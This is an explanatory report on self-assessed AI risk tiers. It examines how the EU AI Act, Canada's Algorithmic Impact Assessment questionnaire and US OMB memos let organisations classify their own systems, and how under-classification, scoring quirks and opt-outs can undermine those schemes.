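# Self-Assessed Risk Tiers for AI: Government Questionnaires and Frontier Safety Thresholds

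## What self-assessed risk tiers are and how they can go wrong

A risk tier is a level of assessed risk that decides which safeguards or duties apply to an AI system. Email spam filters are usually in a low tier, with few or no duties. Software that ranks job applicants is usually in a high tier, and the company behind it may have to test it, keep records and put a human in charge of the result. Under many rules, the organisation that builds or uses the system chooses its tier. This practice, called self-tiering, appears in government policy, legislation and the largest AI developers' own rules.

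The obvious weakness of self-assessment is that whoever picks the tier also pays for the safeguards, and so has a reason to pick a low one. Even people who classify a system in good faith often choose the wrong tier.

### Why rules use tiers, and why organisations choose their own

The best-known tiered rule is the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which entered into force in August 2024. It bans some practices, sets strict rules for high-risk systems, requires transparency from others and leaves the rest largely unregulated. Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Risk levels* that risk under the Act combines the probability of harm with its severity, and that the vast majority of AI applications present no particular risk.

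Safeguards cost money, and no regulator can examine every AI system closely. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (2019) describes risk-based regulation as an attempt to target the riskiest activities, which lowers the burden on the others. The EU's legislators give the same reason in *Recital 26* of the AI Act, which says rules should fit "the intensity and scope of the risks". Fry (2025) reports in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* that proponents expect this approach to reduce the gravest dangers to life and fundamental rights while sparing harmless systems the paperwork. These benefits depend on placing systems in the right tier. Ebers (2024) doubts that the AI Act does this even as written, arguing that it over-regulates some areas and under-regulates others, in part because it rests on little empirical evidence and does not classify risk case by case.

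The main reason to let an organisation assess its own system is that it knows what the system is for, what data go in and who acts on the output. Outsiders often cannot find this out. In *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, the appliedAI Institute for Europe tried to classify 628 German AI start-ups under the AI Act from their websites and product materials, but could not classify 69 of them. One sold a platform that predicts the condition of lithium-ion batteries. The platform could be high-risk if it performs a safety function in critical infrastructure, but the public description did not make clear whether it does.

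The other reason is limited capacity for outside review, meaning a check of the tier by people whom the organisation that assigned it neither employs nor controls. Legislators can demand such review, but somebody has to employ and train the reviewers. *Recital 125* of the EU's AI Act cites the limited experience of professional certifiers as grounds for letting most providers of high-risk systems outside product regulation assess their own compliance, at least at first. That assessment comes after the choice of tier, but the shortage affects both. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, acknowledges in its recitals that national governance and assessment frameworks arrived late. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) accordingly treat classification as a self-assessment for which the provider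 is responsible, under the supervision of national market surveillance authorities.

### Three forms of self-tiering

In a scored questionnaire, each answer earns points and the total determines the risk tier. Canadian federal departments complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a scored questionnaire for automated decisions. It has four impact levels, and the third starts at 51% of the available points.

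A presumption with opt-out treats listed uses as high-risk unless the organisation records why its own use is not. Under *Article 6* of the EU AI Act, a provider can take a listed tool out of the high-risk tier by documenting, for instance, that the tool performs only a narrow procedural task and poses no significant risk.

A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. These thresholds are the core of a frontier safety policy, a company's published rules for testing its most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has a policy that covers help with making biological weapons, among other dangers.

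With a capability threshold, the developer typically both sets the threshold and decides whether the model has crossed it. That decision depends heavily on elicitation, the effort made in testing to bring out the most a model can do, because a weak test may miss a dangerous ability. Some policies address this with a rule-out standard, which applies the higher tier's safeguards unless the developer can show that the model has not reached the threshold. Thresholds can also be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' policies against a list of criteria, and none got more than 23% for setting a risk tolerance, which states how much risk the company will accept.

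Each form of self-assessment can be gamed by choosing answers, descriptions, tests or threshold wording to get a lower tier. A department filling in a questionnaire can understate a decision's effect, and a developer can stop testing early. A provider can describe a product narrowly in its terms of service but sell it broadly. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a clause excluding high-risk uses does not help a provider whose marketing promotes those uses.

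### When a lower tier pays

Under-classification is the placing of a system in a lower tier than its actual risk warrants, by intent or by mistake. Where there is intent, a simple model shows when it pays. Suppose the lower tier saves the organisation duties worth S. An authority catches a wrong tier with probability p, and being caught costs F, counting the fine, the disruption and the loss of reputation. The expected cost of cheating is p times F, so under-classifying pays when

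S > pF.

If S = 500,000 and F = 2,000,000, the break-even probability is S/F, or 25%. If the authority catches fewer than one wrong tier in four, an organisation that cares only about money picks the lower tier. At a detection rate of 5%, F would have to exceed 10,000,000 to deter it. In this model, an organisation that is caught keeps what it has saved. If it must carry out the duties after all, it loses S as well as F, and the break-even probability falls to S/(S + F), or 20%.

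These figures are illustrative and describe no actual regime. Organisations rarely know p, and many comply for reasons the inequality leaves out, such as professional habit or the fear of hurting someone. Estimates exist for S. The appliedAI Institute cites a study done for the Commission that put the first-year cost of compliance for one product at a 50-person firm between €216,000 and €319,000. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) cites estimates of up to €400,000 for some systems. F is harder to estimate. The maximum fine mentioned in that paper, €35 million or 7% of global revenue, applies to the Act's prohibited practices and not to a wrong choice of tier. Under a voluntary company policy with no law behind it, F may be little more than damage to reputation.

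It is unclear whether organisations behave as the inequality predicts. Yew and colleagues study what they call "avoision", conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, and they acknowledge that there is so far little documentation of it under the AI Act. They rely on precedents from other fields. For example, Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle so that American environmental rules would count it as a light truck, a category with lighter requirements than passenger cars. This precedent makes gaming of AI tiers plausible but does not show how often it happens.

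### Honest error near a cut-off

Self-assessment can put a system in too low a tier even when nobody has an incentive to understate the risk. For example, a system might have a true score of 54 on a questionnaire where the high tier starts at 51. If the people filling in the form are honest but their errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5, the system has about a 27% chance of landing in a tier that is too low, because the cut-off is only 0.6 standard deviations below the true score.

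The chance of scoring below the line depends heavily on how far the true score is from it. At a true score of 61 the chance is about 2%, and at 52 it is 42%. Consistent bias also matters. If respondents score two points low on average, the system at 54 behaves like one at 52. This bias can arise without bad faith. Canada's tool, for example, tells respondents who do not know an answer to select the lowest-scoring option. Honest uncertainty and self-interest can also combine. An official who is unsure between two answers, and who knows the higher tier brings more requirements, may choose the lower-scoring one without intending to cheat.

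The standard deviation of 5 is invented, but real raters can be very inconsistent. In computer security, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System gives software flaws a severity score that helps people decide how fast to fix them. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), 59 volunteers repeated their evaluations after nine months, and 68% of them gave different severity ratings than before.

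The closest evidence for AI tiers comes from *Self-Service or Not?*, in which Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) watched or logged 78 employees of one large industrial company as they used a web tool to classify AI systems under the AI Act. Several misread key terms and chose the wrong category. "Safety component", which often determines whether a system is high-risk, has one meaning in the AI Act and another in the EU's machinery rules, so an engineer who knew the machinery rules could misread it without noticing. Participants also struggled to classify systems that had many functions or were still in development. Of the 67 who worked unobserved, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Not all the participants were novices, since some in the observed group rated themselves very familiar with the Act. The study shows that honest misclassification happens and roughly why, but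 it gives no error rate.

### Over-classification

Errors can also put a system in too high a tier. In the example, a system with a true score of 48 has the same 27% chance of scoring 51 or above. Its owner then pays for duties that the risk does not justify, and may delay or drop the product. The system also takes up the time of whoever supervises the high tier.

The EU's 2026 amendment rewrote the definition of "safety component" partly for this reason. According to the recitals, the old wording risked extending the high-risk tier "beyond what is justified". Some practitioners observed by Schnitzer and colleagues also made mistakes that could place a system in too high a tier. When asked about prohibited practices, they considered how somebody might misuse their system instead of what they intended it to do.

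A rule-maker can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Suppose the risk really is high from a score of 51, but the rule-maker lowers the cut-off to 46 as a margin of safety. The chance of missing the system at 54 drops from 27% to about 5%, while the chance of flagging the harmless system at 48 rises from 27% to about 66%. Rule-makers who adopt a rule-out standard make this kind of trade-off on purpose, because they consider missing a model that could cause mass casualties far worse than guarding one that couldn't.

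### What would count as evidence that self-tiering works

Unlike in the example, nobody can look up a system's true score in practice. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) observes that no major framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) finds no official method for calculating risk under the Act, although the Act leaves part of the assessment to providers and deployers. Evidence that self-assessment puts systems in the right tier therefore has to be indirect, and three tests are available.

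One is agreement between independent raters. If two competent people, working apart from the same facts, put a system in different tiers, at least one of them is wrong. In the example above, two honest raters scoring the system at 54 would disagree about its tier 40% of the time. Raw percentages flatter the raters when most systems belong in the low tier, so researchers use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

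κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If two raters each put 10% of systems in the high tier and agree on 90% of all systems, kappa is only 0.44, because chance alone would give 82% agreement. Each rater has left out half of the systems that the other called high-risk. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four trained raters sorted 87 legal requirements of the AI Act into categories. Kappa between pairs ranged from 0.46 to 0.83, and the usual threshold for substantial agreement is 0.61. Agreement was lowest where the task required the most judgement. However, the raters were sorting requirements, not AI systems. Even high agreement would not prove the tiers right, since raters can make the same mistake.

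A better test is whether the tiers match later outcomes, meaning that systems in low tiers stay harmless and models that tested below a threshold turn out to lack the ability. Comparing harm across tiers will not show this, because a high-risk system with good safeguards may cause less harm than a neglected low-risk one. Serious harms from systems in low tiers are more informative, but they may be few and slow to appear. There has been little time for such evidence to appear under the AI Act, which takes full effect only in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

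The remaining test is whether ratings change when someone checks them. Honest errors should produce corrections in both directions, and if most systems belong in the low tier, many of those corrections should be downward. A run of upward corrections suggests that assessors had an incentive to rate their systems low, or that the form is biased toward low ratings. The reviewer must choose cases at random, though, because a reviewer who checks only suspicious low ratings will find mostly upward corrections whatever the cause.

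The reviewer should also not see the first rating, because starting from it tends to inflate agreement. The appliedAI Institute had five language models vote on each start-up's uses, then had two experts review the labels and override them only when they thought them wrong. The final labels matched the models' in 89.6% of 559 cases. The models had labelled as high-risk all 142 start-ups that ended up as high-risk, and 49 of the 270 that ended up as low-risk. By the final labels, the models over-classified and never missed a high-risk case, but those labels were not independent of the models' votes.

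The share of systems in each tier is no substitute for these tests. In 2021 the Commission expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The appliedAI Institute put the share at 25.4% of the start-ups it could classify, but it counted each company by its riskiest product and did not consider whether any could use the opt-out.

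## Canada's scored questionnaire for automated decisions

Canadian federal departments use software to help decide who gets a visa, which benefit claims need further review and which parcels to inspect at the border. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to rate how much harm such a system could do before they put it into use. The Treasury Board is a committee of cabinet ministers that sets rules for the federal administration, and the Secretariat is its staff. The directive took effect in April 2019 and gave departments until April 2020 to comply, according to the archived copy in AGORA's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making (Canada)*.

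The rating comes from the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online scored questionnaire. The assistant deputy minister whose programme will use the system is responsible for the assessment, unless the head of the department names somebody else. This official has the inside knowledge that justifies self-assessment, but also a reason to want a low rating.

### From answers to impact level

As of May 2026, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire has 65 questions about risk in six areas, worth up to 169 points in total.

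| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Examples of what they cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients, legal authority |
| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, who built it, who is accountable |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it learns in use |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | The kind of decision the system makes or supports |
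| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health and income, and how reversible they are |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, bias |

Another 41 questions cover how the department manages those risks. They are worth up to 77 points, with 10 for consultations and 67 for measures such as audit trails, data checks and privacy protection.

Call the points from the risk questions R and the points from the mitigation questions M. The final score C is then

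C = R, if M is below 80% of the maximum attainable mitigation score;

C = 0.85 × R, if M is 80% of that maximum or more.

The impact level, which is Canada's name for the risk tier, depends on C as a percentage of 169. Level I runs from 0% to 25%, Level II from 26% to 50%, Level III from 51% to 75% and Level IV from 76% to 100%.

Because the points are added together, a severe effect on people does not by itself produce a high level. A system with the maximum score for both decision and impact gets 60 points from those two areas, or 36% of the total, which alone would place it in Level II. Any real system would also score points elsewhere, but it would need at least 26 more from the questions about the project, the technology and the data to reach Level III. The data questions are worth more points than the impact questions. Yet the directive describes the levels mainly by their effects on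 people. Level IV decisions, for example, often have effects that are "irreversible and perpetual". A system could fit that description and still score well below 76%, the minimum for Level IV.

The written rules also leave two details to the tool's software. The first is how to round scores that fall between the published bands for Levels II and III, such as 85 points (50.3%) and 86 points (50.9%). Rounding to the nearest whole number would put 85 points in Level II and 86 in Level III, while dropping the fraction would put both in Level II. The second is which points count as "attainable". If the tool excludes questions that do not apply to a project, such as privacy questions for a system that uses no personal information, the 80% mark could be lower than 80% of the full 77 points.

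### What each level requires

The main duties below come from the April 2023 text of the directive. The Secretariat has since amended and renumbered it, but the overall scheme remains.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | One expert | One expert | Two experts |
| Notice to clients | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus published details of the system | As Level III |
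| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person must decide | A person must decide |
| Explanation | General, published | General, published | Individual, with each refusal | Individual, with each refusal |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Recurring courses, with a check on completion |
| Plans for system outages | None | None | Required | Required |
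| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of department | Treasury Board |

From Level II upwards, a department must also carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how the system affects different groups of people. At every level, it must consult its lawyers, test the system for bias, monitor the results and tell clients how to challenge a decision.

Moving from Level II to Level III requires a human decision-maker for every case, which can cancel much of the saving that made automation attractive. A department whose score lands near 51%, where Level III begins, therefore has a good deal to gain from scoring a few points lower.

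### A worked example

Suppose a department builds a system to assess applications for a benefit, and its answers to the risk questions come to 90 points. That is 90/169, or 53%, and puts the system in Level III. The department scores 62 out of 77 on mitigation. Since 62/77 is 80.5%, it qualifies for the deduction:

0.85 × 90 = 76.5, and 76.5/169 = 45%.

The system is now in Level II, so the software may refuse an applicant without a person making the final decision. The directive no longer entitles refused applicants to an individual explanation, although other law may still entitle them to reasons. The department can replace training courses with written documentation and skip the outage plans. It no longer has to publish the extra details about the system, and its head no longer has to approve the launch. The directive still requires one peer reviewer, the analysis of effects on different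 groups and the plain-language notice.

With 61 mitigation points instead of 62, the department would have 79.2% of the available points and get no deduction, so the system would stay in Level III. That one point lowers the risk score by 13.5 points. The deduction moves systems with raw scores from 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II, and those with scores from 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III. A system that qualifies for the deduction needs about 152 of the 169 risk points to reach Level IV. Systems with raw scores from 44 to 49 drop from Level II to Level I, which does not require peer review.

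One argument for the deduction is that the risk remaining after safeguards is what matters to the public. Another is that departments are more likely to plan safeguards early if they gain something by it. But the safeguards that earn the deduction differ from the ones it removes. An audit trail helps someone reconstruct a bad decision afterwards, but it does not put a person in charge of the decision. Some mitigation questions also cover things departments have to do anyway, such as providing a way to appeal. Consultations account for only 10 of the 77 points, so a department with full marks for its other measures would score 67 and pass the 80% mark without consulting anyone.

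The Secretariat says that carrying out the measures required at a given level "does not alter the impact level". A department at Level III therefore cannot move to Level II just by appointing a human decision-maker. But it can complete a new assessment with updated information, and better answers to the mitigation questions could then earn it the deduction.

Much of the form depends on the department's own account, as a real assessment shows. Employment and Social Development Canada, which runs the country's employment insurance, developed a machine-learning model to deal with a backlog of benefit recalculations. In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model, the department says officers will be able to concentrate on the cases that matter most to claimants or to the insurance programme. Asked how it will keep the system limited to the client needs it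 has identified, the department begins by promising to adhere strictly to the directive and its approval process, which any department subject to the directive could write about any system.

The model looks for cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. If it is wrong about a case, a claimant may go without money that an officer would have found, a risk that is easy to leave out of an assessment. In 2024 the Secretariat proposed asking departments directly how serious it would be if a system wrongly included or overlooked somebody, on a scale from little impact to very high impact. It listed the question among additions meant to fill gaps in the form or support other parts of that year's review.

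### Where the design favours a low score

The Secretariat says to give unknown answers to risk questions the lowest score, so an unknown risk counts as a low one. If all 65 questions had equal weight, each would add at most 2.6 points. If three answers that should have scored the maximum were unknown, the system in the example would then drop from 90 points to about 82, or 49%, which would put it in Level II before any deduction. Actual weights vary, so one answer may change the score by more or less than this.

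The same instruction has the opposite effect on the mitigation questions. A department that does not know whether it will have an audit trail gets no credit for one, so it is less likely to reach the 80% needed for the deduction. But this does not cancel out the effect on the risk questions, because the deduction is all or nothing. A department that misses it keeps its raw score, which still lacks any points left out because of unknown answers.

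Departments first complete the form at the beginning of the design phase, when they know least. The Secretariat advises them to use a team with expertise in the clients, the business process, the data and the design of the system. A group drawn only from an IT unit may be able to answer every question about the algorithm but very few about how a refusal affects an applicant's income or health. Under the instruction for unknown answers, those gaps would lower the rating in the area most relevant to harm to people.

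Departments may run the questionnaire as often as they like during a project before anyone else sees the result. In version 0.10.0 of the online tool, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the answers stay on the user's computer and the government has no access to them. The tool displays the raw score, the mitigation score and the impact level. It is open source, so anyone can study the code to see how the scoring works.

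Repetition has an honest use. A team can see early on that a planned feature would put its system in Level III, and then drop the feature. But it also gives a department several chances at a low score. In the earlier example of the system with a true score of 54, a single honest attempt had a 27% chance of landing too low. If three people fill in the form independently and the department keeps the lowest result, the chance is

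1 − 0.726³ = 62%.

Colleagues who share the same documents tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the figure. Someone who deliberately changes answers after seeing the score can raise the figure well above 62%. Because the attempts are private, a reader of the published form cannot tell how many were made.

### Systems outside the questionnaire

A department can avoid the score altogether if its system falls outside the directive. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five conditions, all of which a system must meet to be inside:

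- The user is one of about 97 federal institutions that count as departments.
- The department developed or bought the system after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified it since.
- The system makes or supports an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests.
- It replaces or assists human judgement.
- It is in use on real clients, which includes live pilots but excludes laboratory tests.

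These conditions cover rule-based software as well as AI, including systems that only give an officer a score or a summary. Keeping a human in charge of the final decision does not exempt a department.

The hardest scope rule to enforce is the one that depends on whether a system's task involves judgement. A system is in scope if it sorts applications by complexity using criteria it has derived itself, but not if it sorts them by age or province under rules set in legislation. Many systems fall in between, using rules that an experienced official has distilled from years of practice. The guide puts those in scope too, but a department that regards its rules as a plain reading of the regulations may conclude in good faith that its system is out of scope. The department makes this decision itself, with advice from its own lawyers where needed. A system it leaves out has no published assessment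 and no peer reviewer, so a mistake about scope is harder to discover than a wrong level.

Canada's immigration department has used a tool called Chinook since 2018. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes how it condenses complex visa files into simplified views so that officers can decide faster. Immigration lawyers complained that officers were relying on the condensed version and issuing generic refusals. The department replies that Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel, is not AI and makes no decisions. This reply would not be enough to exempt Chinook under the scope guide, since the directive also covers tools that are not AI, including those that present client information to an officer. Chinook's age is a better defence, because the directive covers a tool from 2018 only if the department has significantly modified it since April 2020.

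Other exclusions do not depend on how a system works. The directive does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, because of its founding law, or the Canadian Armed Forces, because they are not legally a department. It also does not bind national security systems, although the government encourages the departments that run them to comply as far as they can. The 2023 text also exempted bodies that report to Parliament, such as the Auditor General, but the Secretariat proposed ending that exemption in 2024. A department covered by the directive can ask a government-wide architecture board for an exception from particular requirements, but it must give its reasons in writing.

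### Publication and the second assessment

Departments must publish their final results on the Open Government Portal, the federal website for public data. Anyone can then read and challenge the answers, so giving an obviously false answer is risky. The directive also requires departments to update the results on a regular schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

The Secretariat wants a department to complete the form twice, at the start of design and again shortly before launch. The second assessment accounts for much of what the team could not know the first time, and the department publishes the revised result as final. The score can rise if a planned safeguard was dropped during development and the project no longer qualifies for the 15% deduction.

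Comparing first and second assessments would help test whether early ratings tend to be too low. But departments have to publish only the final version, so outsiders generally cannot make the comparison. The Secretariat could make it from departments' existing files if the departments kept their first assessments.

### Who may review the rating

From Level II upwards, a department must have at least one expert review the system, and from Level IV at least two. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* allows a wide choice:

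- experts from federal, provincial or municipal government;
- university and college faculty;
- researchers from civil society groups, including trade unions and professional associations;
- outside vendors and individuals from other external organisations;
- members of an advisory board that the Secretariat specifies.

Reviewers normally need five years' relevant experience and must be able to get a security clearance. The guide recommends using several reviewers even where one is enough, because few people can judge both the statistics and the ethics of a system.

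Reviewers first check the department's answers against the documents and confirm the impact level. If discrepancies call for a new assessment, reviewers should stop until the department has dealt with them. The final report must include a statement validating the level. This is more than many self-tiering schemes require, and it applies to Level II as well as the higher levels, so a reviewer would still check the drop from Level III to Level II in the worked example.

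How independent the review is depends on the reviewer. The department chooses the reviewer, supplies the documents and may pay a fee. Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, which the guide says include payment for the review, and the department decides whether it has dealt with them adequately. Choosing a reviewer from outside the department is recommended but not required. The guide also warns against two departments reviewing each other's work, presumably because they might be tempted to do so. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the visa triage system, which sorts applications for temporary visas by risk level. The council is separate from the immigration department but part of the same government.

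No central body has to approve the level before launch, whereas New South Wales has a review committee for some of its self-assessments. Peer reviewers start from the department's own rating instead of scoring the system blind. Level I systems get no peer review, so a system that belongs in Level II but scores 25% is placed in Level I and misses the review that might have caught the error.

Even successful reviews leave little evidence of what they corrected. If a reviewer finds that a system belongs one level higher, the department should correct its assessment before the review continues, and the final report can then show no remaining discrepancies. This is sensible for the system concerned, but someone reading a hundred such reports could find every level validated and not know how many levels the reviewers had changed. Departments could solve this by publishing the original level next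 to the corrected one.

### How many assessments exist

Few departments published assessments at first. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, citing the *Globe and Mail*, reported that only one had appeared, from the Treasury Board itself. The newspaper also found that the Department of National Defence had failed to carry out an assessment for one of its projects. By August 2024, 22 had been published, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024), a privacy research group. More have followed, including one for facial recognition in the passport programme, released in August 2025 according to the Open Government Portal.

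The number of AI systems in government is far larger. In November 2025 the government released its first federal AI register. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses the full register, which lists 409 systems from 42 organisations. About 39% of the systems (roughly 160) are in production, and another 44% are in development. About 21% use personal information.

The counts of 22 and 160 are not directly comparable, so they do not show that departments have ignored the directive six times out of seven. They are more than a year apart, and the register includes systems that need no assessment, such as research tools and chatbots that point people to government websites. It also includes systems from the Canada Revenue Agency, which the directive does not cover. The directive also applies to some software that is not AI and may not be in the register.

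The directive can also cover internal systems, which Das and colleagues found make up 86% of the register. Under the scope guide, a tool used only by officials is covered if it helps them decide about a client. One system in the register picks out essential details for officers who review employers' requests to hire foreign workers. Another, at the border agency, matches names across data sets to flag high-risk travellers and goods, and draws on 28 collections of personal information. Both resemble the guide's examples of covered systems, although the second might qualify for the national security exclusion.

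A proper estimate of compliance would apply the five conditions to each system in production and look for a published assessment. The register makes this difficult because almost a quarter of its entries do not specify what data the system uses, and the fields that Das and colleagues list do not include an impact level or a link to an assessment. If departments had to enter the level, or state why the directive does not apply, anyone could make the estimate quickly.

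The timing of assessments is also a problem. In testimony published on openparliament.ca, a witness told members of Parliament that the only known assessment for ArriveCAN, the app travellers used to enter Canada during the pandemic, came a year and a half after the app's introduction. The portal partly supports this account, as it lists an assessment of the app's recognition of vaccination certificates with a release date of 27 October 2021. That feature may have been the only part of ArriveCAN that fell under the directive, in which case the delay was shorter than the witness implied. If earlier versions also supported decisions about travellers, the department should have assessed them before launch.

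### What the Treasury Board's own reviews found

The Secretariat reviews the directive every two years or so, and its reviews are the best official evidence on how the scheme works. The third, *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, listed peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges. Departments did not have to publish their peer reviews or finish them by a particular stage, and it was unclear when they had to release the assessments. The April 2023 version of the directive closed these gaps by requiring both documents before a system goes into production.

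The fourth review began in 2024, five years after the directive took effect. Its first stated goal, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), was to "increase and verify departmental compliance". The Secretariat was still proposing a routine way to check compliance, in which the responsible assistant deputy minister would approve every assessment and send the Secretariat a signed summary of how the system meets the directive. The Secretariat would use these summaries for an annual public report.

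Another proposal removed an option in the 2023 text that let a department publish a system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of having an expert review the system. The Secretariat objected that journal referees were unlikely to examine the technical and ethical questions as broadly as the directive intended. Referees would also have had little reason to check the impact level. The current peer-review guide no longer mentions the journal option, and the Secretariat's 2026 instructions refer to a duty to approve assessments, so at least some of the proposals appear to have taken effect.

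The questionnaire has grown from 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions in 2024 to 65 and 41 now. The added questions make it harder to overlook a risk, but a score of 45% on an old form may not represent the same degree of risk as 45% on a new one. To check whether departments' ratings have fallen gradually over the years, researchers would first have to rescore the older assessments.

The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that Benoit Deshaies, a Secretariat official who helped write the third review, said the assessments had improved over five years but still varied in quality. Departments do not have to work with Deshaies's team, but Deshaies suggested that those that do tend to produce stronger assessments. This is an insider's impression, and departments that ask for help may already be the more careful ones. The Secretariat has since listed a separate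 guide to completing the form in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, to make answers better and more consistent.

Independent researchers have so far studied what the documents leave out more than whether the levels are right. Das, Ahmed and colleagues compared the visa triage assessment and its peer review with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The official documents stressed transparency and procedural safeguards. Applicants were using one another's experiences to try to work out why they had been refused, and many were harmed by the wait itself, which the assessment did not adequately capture. People who post about their visa problems are not typical of all applicants, and the researchers did not rescore the form. Still, even a careful and well-meaning department will leave a harm out of the total if the form has no question about it, or only a weak one.

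## US federal agencies: deciding which uses are high-impact

US federal agencies decide whether each use of AI is "high-impact", rather than adding up points as Canadian departments do. Seven safeguards apply to high-impact uses. The rule comes from *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo numbered M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies spend money and run their operations.

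The memo, dated 3 April 2025, requires each agency to have a Chief AI Officer and publish an annual inventory of its AI uses. The safeguards do not apply to intelligence agencies or national security systems, and the Department of Defense does not have to publish an inventory. Most of the published inventories show which uses the agency rates as high-impact, so outsiders can follow individual decisions, which they cannot do with Canada's AI register.

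### The "principal basis" test

A use is high-impact when the AI's output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect. The effect must be in one of six areas, including civil rights and privacy, access to housing or jobs, access to critical government services, and human health and safety.

The memo also lists 15 kinds of use presumed to be high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, assessing the risk posed by foreigners who want to enter the country, and deciding who keeps a benefit. An agency can still classify its own use as not high-impact by determining that the output is not a principal basis for any such decision. This opt-out is much like the exemption in the EU AI Act.

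The memo does not specify how much weight an output must carry to count as a principal basis. Under the memo, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an agency cannot opt out just because an official signs off. But a footnote adds that AI can form part of a process in a listed area without being high-impact, provided the decision does not rest mainly on its output. Suppose a tool gives benefit claims a fraud score, and an official investigates only claims that score above 80. The official makes every decision, but the score largely determines who is investigated, so it is a principal basis. The agency would have a better case for opting out if the official read every file in full and used the score only to choose which to read first.

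The test already appeared in the memo's predecessor, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10, 2024), which defined two high tiers, "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", by whether the output was "a principal basis" for a decision. The larger change was to the list of presumed uses. In 2024, the presumption applied if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome in a listed area. Under the 2025 memo, it applies only if the AI serves as a principal basis. Read literally, the new wording means a listed use that fails the test is never presumed high-impact, so the agency can rate it "not high-impact" without recording a reason.

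The 2025 memo also dropped some duties, including telling people when AI has contributed to a decision against them and offering them a human alternative where feasible.

### Seven safeguards and three ways around them

For a high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the AI before deployment;
- write an impact assessment;
- monitor the AI once it is in use;
- train the people who operate it;
- provide human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
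- give affected people a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback.

An agency employee who did not help develop the system must independently review the impact assessment. The reviewer's comments go to the official who signs to accept the risk. This review happens only after the agency has placed the use in the high-impact tier, so no independent reviewer has to look at a decision to opt a use out of that tier.

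Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the safeguards in place or stop using the AI. They can avoid some or all of the safeguards by opting out, running the use as a pilot or granting a waiver.

| | Opt-out | Pilot | Waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing | The Chief AI Officer | The Chief AI Officer, who may not delegate |
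| Grounds | The output is not a principal basis | Limited scale and duration | The safeguard would increase overall risk or badly impede critical operations |
| Safeguards that still apply | None | Those that are practicable | All except the waived ones |
| Report to OMB | On request | Not specified | Within 30 days |
| Publication | Summary and justification | Not specified | Summary and justification |
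| Yearly renewal | Not specified | Not specified | Required |

An official can therefore avoid all seven safeguards with less paperwork than a Chief AI Officer needs to waive one. Under the 2024 memo, only the Chief AI Officer could approve an opt-out, and had to document a risk assessment and report to OMB within 30 days. The 2025 memo is unclear about reporting, since its closing table requires agencies to report opt-outs to OMB directly, but its main text requires this only on request. The inventory instructions in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) explain how to report waivers but not opt-outs, and include no field for the reason for an opt-out.

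Waivers are rare, perhaps because it is easier for agencies to rate a use as not high-impact. FedScoop's *Here's how federal agencies say they're tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) looked at 20 agencies' compliance plans and found none that reported approving a waiver. By April 2026 the Department of Energy had one, for a tool at Los Alamos that searches documents for lessons learned. The department had already rated the tool as not high-impact, so the tool did not need a waiver.

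### The 2025 inventory

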